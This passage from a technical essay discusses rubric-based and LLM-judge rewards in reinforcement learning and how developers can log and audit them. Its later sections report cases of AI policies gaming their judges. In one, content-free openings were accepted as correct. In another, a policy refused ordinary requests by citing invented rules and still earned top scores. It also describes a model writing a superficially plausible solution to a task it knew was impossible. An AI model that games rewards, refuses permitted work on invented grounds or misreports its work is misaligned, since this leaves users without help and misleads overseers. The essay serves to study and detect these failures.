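A fixed sum of scores can prevent a judge from identifying a failure and then disregarding it. In an example from *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that response B failed this requirement, then chose B anyway because it explained the problem better. If the criteria had been scored separately and completeness had been given enough weight, B would have lost.

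### Who writes the criteria

The hard pairs in *RubricBench* also show how much the criteria matter. People wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. Zhang and colleagues then compared judges with no criteria, judges that wrote their own, and judges that used the human-written ones.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
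| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some scores are below 50% because the researchers looked for pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also selected pairs on which judges reasoned badly, so the advantage of human criteria is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

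The models mostly failed to work out what mattered. Five methods of writing criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human ones, and most of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion at all. (Those extra criteria weren't necessarily wrong.)

In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the response to ask for the rate. The model's criteria cover the arithmetic instead, so a response that assumes 3% scores better. An auditor could confirm every criterion score for that response and still miss that it should have asked for the rate.

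The difference was largest for safety, where judges were right 25% to 39% of the time with their own criteria and 89% to 95% of the time with human criteria. Generating more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of sampled rubrics increased from 4 to 32.

Gunjal and colleagues got a more favourable result in medicine. A policy trained on model-written criteria scored 35.9% on HealthBench, about the same as the 34.8% for one trained on human-written criteria. But the model that wrote the criteria had a reference answer to work from, and without it the policy's score fell to 32.0%. Models seem to be fairly good at turning an expert's answer into criteria and much worse at predicting what an expert would look for. A developer who uses reference answers to generate criteria should keep them in the audit trail, since much of the standard comes from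 them.

### How much written criteria miss

Even a good rubric may leave out things that people care about but find hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much rubrics miss. They collected 2.8 million texts with recorded outcomes, such as stories that readers upvoted, papers that conferences accepted and code that maintainers merged. They trained two kinds of model to predict these outcomes. The first uses program checks and written criteria scored by a language model. The second, the full model, learns from the text itself and can also use the criterion scores.

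They measure accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so they calculate the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture as

$$\text{share captured} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on short stories, the criteria reach 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share is 0.165 divided by 0.292, or 57%.

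| What the models predict | AUC with criteria | AUC of the full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on stories | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of papers by a conference | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Votes on maths answers | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes on jokes | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Replies by US agencies to public comments | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
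| Accepted answers to programming questions | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |

The data set defines 42 tasks, but only 28 have the results needed for this calculation.

On average, the criteria capture about 85% of the preference in humour, almost as much as in code (86%), compared with about 61% in creative writing and peer review. Individual humour tasks vary from 68% to 96%. The paper's introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review, where it says criteria capture only 61% to 85% of the preference, while a later section describes humour as highly explainable. Both descriptions fit the results because humour is at the top of that range. Programs can check only about 30% of the preference in humour, so most of what the criteria capture there depends on a language model's judgment.

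How much the criteria captured depended on the type of judgment as well as the subject. They captured the most when experts picked a few winners and the least when large numbers of people voted. This is a reason for concern about preference labels from large groups of raters, although none of these tasks asked people to compare chatbot responses.

Adding criteria helped only up to a point. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668. Better prompts and better judges also left a gap. However, the criteria came from existing collections or from language models. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and the *RubricBench* results suggest that experts might do better.

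The criteria missed information that helped predict citations. When the full model and the criteria-based model disagreed about which paper in a group would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. Two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria-based model did, and they often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea. They could name these qualities but often found it hard to describe them further.

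A reward based only on the criteria would give little credit for such qualities. The researchers asked both models to choose among machine-written stories. The one using criteria favoured rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, ambiguity and voice. They didn't train a policy on either model's preferences, so the prediction that rubric training would make stories worse in this way is still untested.

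### Whether the missing part is worth keeping

Some of what criteria miss may be bias that a developer would be glad to leave out. In the job experiment, for example, a neural reward model could learn stereotypes in the labels that the rubric mostly couldn't capture, so the neural model would predict those labels better. In the calculation above, that advantage would look like a preference people can't put into words.

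Spangher and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the effect of features that shouldn't count, such as length, from the full model's predictions. For story upvotes, the model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, which removed a little over 40% of its lead over the criteria. For conference acceptance, it fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the criteria's AUC, so unwanted features may explain the whole lead. The full model stayed ahead in only 3 of the 13 tasks they checked.

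This test is deliberately harsh on the full model. A longer story may be better partly because it has room to develop its characters, and subtracting the effect of length also removes that advantage. The amount of worthwhile but unstated preference probably lies between the figures before and after the subtraction.

Separately scored criteria can miss some of what raters like, and how much this matters depends on the task. A developer training a model to give hiring advice has good reason to accept such a reward, because some of the missing preferences may be discriminatory. For fiction, the same choice could remove much of what makes a story worth reading.

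A developer can also add a rule-based score to the score from a scalar reward model, as Mu and colleagues did. If the log records the two scores separately, an auditor can find every pair of responses for which adding the scalar score reversed the rule-based ranking, and read those pairs first.

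## Recording and sampling rewards during policy optimization

A critique or a set of criterion scores records only the middle of the process that turns a response into the number that changes the policy. For a complete audit trail, developers also need to save the steps before and after it during training, because they may be unable to recover them later.

### What to store for each reward

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the cable-package problem with the earlier rubric, which gives 5 points for the correct answer, 3 for explaining each step and 1 for a clear layout. The developer also wants solutions in a fixed format, so the rubric makes up 80% of the reward and a format check the other 20%. A complete record for the wrong solution, $42, could look like this:

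| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt and full response | The cable-package problem and the $42 solution |
| Training step and policy version | Step 600, checkpoint 12 |
| Judge | Model name, exact version and the instructions it received |
| Principles or rubric | Rubric version 3, weights 5, 3 and 1, all criteria active |
| Judge's complete output | Correct 0, explained 1, clear layout 1, with a written reason for each |
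| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, one sample, random seed |
| Rule that turns the output into a number | Points divided by 9, which gives 0.44 |
| Other rewards and penalties | Format score 1, so the reward is 0.8 × 4/9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.56 |
| Rescaling | Group average 0.50, standard deviation 0.05, which gives +1.1 |

The right solution, which gives $34 in a single line, scores 0.56 on the rubric but 0 on format. Its reward is 0.44, which becomes −1.1 after rescaling. Training makes the wrong solution more likely and the right one less likely.

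If the log leaves out the format score, an auditor will calculate 0.44 for the wrong solution and 0.56 for the right one. With the rescaled values, the auditor could at least tell that something is missing. If the log leaves those out too, the auditor would probably conclude that training favoured the right solution. Rereading the judge's explanations wouldn't help, because the judge scored every criterion correctly.

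Rewards often have several parts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, gives the rubric a weight of 0.5, format 0.2, citations 0.2 and search 0.1. A report that scores 0.3 lower than another on the rubric can still earn a higher total reward if its format score is sufficiently higher. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a policy trained on yes-or-no legal questions stopped giving answers. The training logs showed that the reward for length had led the policy to use its whole token budget before reaching the answer line.

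The reward also depends on how the score is extracted. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges rate responses from 0 to 9 and, like Lee and colleagues, used the probability-weighted average rating as the reward, so the reward can differ from the score the judge writes. The developer has to store the rating probabilities, because a judge that samples its reasoning may reason differently if run again.

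Some methods change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. The record of each reward therefore has to list the criteria that were active. The judge scores all the criteria anyway, so the developer can also log the full score without any extra judging.

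An auditor should be able to use the judge's version to look up how it was trained. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge only on the output fields that a program can check and leaves its free-form reasoning unsupervised. A log of that judge's output would therefore contain scores from supervised fields alongside unsupervised reasons.

For an agent that works in many steps, the recorded response has to include all of them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two models to check the agents' runs for reward hacking. In one task, both models found it in 41 runs, and in every case the evidence came from the run as a whole, not directly from the visible code.

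Saving storage space is a weak reason to keep an incomplete log. At four characters per token, a 500-token response and a 500-token critique together take up about 4 kilobytes, so a million such pairs would take up about 4 gigabytes.

### What critiques revealed when policies exploited their judges

A complete log is useful only if someone can spot a problem in it. Several teams have seen policies learn to exploit generative judges and rubrics, but the teams rarely discovered this from the critiques.

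In the simplest case, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no, without a critique. During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy was writing only opening phrases, with no solution, and the judge kept marking them correct.

The researchers then tested ten content-free responses on other judges. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10.4%, while o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%. Asking a judge to reason step by step didn't reliably prevent these errors. Training a judge on 20,000 examples of empty openings, labelled as wrong, brought the acceptance rate close to zero.

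Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges that had to explain every criterion score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

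| Judge used in training | Subject | Agreement with the three models before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave a response credit, each with the judge's explanation. The judges had accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted something that was only related to the requirement. A careful reader could catch many of these mistakes by comparing the explanation with the response. The researchers found them because other judges disagreed.

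This problem would have been hard to predict from a test on a fixed set of responses. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 against medical experts' labels on a measure that weights passes and fails equally, and the three frontier models scored between 79.7 and 80.9. But in training, GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance, but larger policies trained with GPT-4o-mini showed the same rise.

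Yang and colleagues saw scores diverge in a similar way with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent check. On medical questions from outside the training set, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Leaving randomly chosen criteria out of the reward reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, Claude's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when about half the criteria were left out, compared with 21.5 points when all were used.

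Correct criterion scores can also hide a problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded a response for including something, and only 8.6% covered factual correctness or things to avoid.

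Part of that reversal may come from the instructions. When the models graded without the rubric, the researchers told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that the rubric had encouraged. Either way, an auditor who checked only the criterion scores would have missed the decline. To find it, the auditor would have needed to read whole answers without the rubric.

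Liu and colleagues found an exploit that also fooled the independent judge. They trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then used gpt-oss-120b to check the policies. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning, the policies eventually earned nearly perfect rewards while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell, so comparing the two exposed the problem. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, so the comparison missed the exploit.

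The researchers discovered why by reading the outputs. One policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and then praised its own refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 outputs they inspected. It also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

In the judgment that the researchers printed, a user had asked for an essay on habits that lead to success. gpt-oss-120b treated an invented ban on essays as real, wrote that there was "no adversarial content" and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The critique would have reassured anyone who read it alone, but someone who compared it with the prompt could have noticed the trick, because the ban it mentions appears nowhere in the user's request.

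### How many records to read

If a share $p$ of all rewards comes from an exploit, the chance that $n$ random records include at least one example is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose an exploit earns 0.1% of rewards. A sample of 300 records then has a 26% chance of containing it. An auditor who recognizes the exploit every time it appears needs about 3,000 records for a 95% chance of finding it, and one who misses it half the time needs about 6,000.

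Even a rare exploit matters, because training makes rewarded behavior more common. In a run with 1.3 million responses, an exploit that appears in 0.1% of them is rewarded 1,300 times. Exploits tend to cluster, so an auditor can look where they are more likely to be.

| Where the auditor samples | Assumption | Share of records with the exploit | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
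| Whole run | None | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Last tenth of the run | The exploit appears only there | 1% | About 300 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | Every exploit scores that high | 10% | About 30 |
| Records flagged by a model | The model flags 80% of exploits and 5% of other records | 1.6% | About 190 |

If the assumption behind a targeted sample is wrong, the auditor may find nothing, no matter how many records they read. They should therefore keep a random sample too, which also lets them estimate how common an exploit is.

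When a bad response gets a high reward, training reinforces it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that wrongly accepting bad answers is generally more damaging than wrongly rejecting good ones. Under GRPO, the auditor should look for responses that scored much higher than others to the same prompt, because training uses the difference in scores. High scores become less informative late in a run, when nearly every response may get the maximum.

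The policies in Liu and colleagues' study improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. An auditor should read records from just before and just after such a rise. The auditor should also chart response length, since its collapse exposed the exploit that Zhao and colleagues found. A steady rise in reward isn't reassuring by itself. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

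Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that works without a second judge. They had the policy write responses while seeing the rubric, then calculated how much less likely those responses were without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the scores given by the frontier models peaked. The scores given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising almost to the end.

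**Disagreement between judges.** A second judge can identify suspicious records by disagreeing with the first, but good judges are expensive. Yang and colleagues paid 20 times as much per token for Claude as for GPT-4o-mini, so they used Claude only every 20 steps. Comparing judges also won't reveal mistakes they share, as happened with the invented rules. The second judge should at least come from a different developer and play no part in training the first.

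Known answers provide a check that works even when two judges agree. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to make its evaluator accept wrong solutions, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

### Letting another model read the records

A model can read far more records than a person. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by planting known biases in a judge. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478.

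They then gave an AI agent the training step, prompt, response, score and rubric for each record, but no critiques. The agent compared early responses with late ones, formed a theory about what had changed, counted how often the change occurred and narrowed down when it began. It detected the exploit in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the exploit in three of the six runs, even when given the scores.

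A steady increase in self-praise among high-scoring responses looks suspicious, even though a single response that praises itself may look harmless. The agent's advantage came from comparing records over time, so the training step recorded with each response may be as useful to an auditor as the critique. But all six runs in this comparison contained an exploit, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

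False alarms matter because most records contain no exploit. Suppose a model reads one million records, of which 1,000 contain an exploit. If it catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 800 real cases and 49,950 false ones. A person who reads about 190 flagged records is likely to find a real case, but can't treat a flag as proof. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used examples from the same tasks to set the false-alarm rate at 5%, and reports that accurate calibration was difficult without them.

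Text that fools the judge can also fool the model that reads the records. Liu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about the invented rules, and it still failed to detect them. If the developer lowers the reward whenever the reading model flags a record, training also rewards the policy for fooling that model. At least one reader should therefore have no influence on the reward, and people should read some of the records that no model flagged.

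### What developers disclose

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a scalar preference model as the reward. In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI added a rule-based score to the score from such a model. These papers don't establish what either company uses now.

More recent statements are less specific. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment partly to improvements in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but it doesn't say there whether the grader was a scalar model, a model that writes critiques or a rubric. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under EU rules, covers types and quantities of training data. Even a complete list of the data wouldn't show how the company scored the responses that the model wrote during training.

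Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 has a section on the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. The forum post *System card* (Taucher, 2025) quotes an example from it in which the model recognizes in its private notes that a theorem-proving task is impossible but writes a superficially reasonable solution anyway. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used summarization tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts, according to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of that model's system card.

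That review covered far more than the 3,000 records needed to find an exploit that accounts for 0.1% of rewards, provided the tools could recognize it. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the findings. A transcript that the developer chose proves that a behaviour occurred, but outsiders can't use it to estimate how common the behaviour was. To explain the reward, they would also need the grader's output and the rule that converted it into a number.

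Publishing the principles doesn't fill this gap. Gaebler and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as one of few public specifications that cover a broad range of behaviour, but their conflicting weights for sycophancy showed that the text alone doesn't determine the reward.

None of these recent statements identifies the type of reward model or offers outsiders a random sample of reward records. These omissions aren't evidence that the companies use scalar models or keep poor logs. But a developer could state the type in one sentence, and could let an outside auditor draw the sample under a confidentiality agreement without publishing any private prompts.
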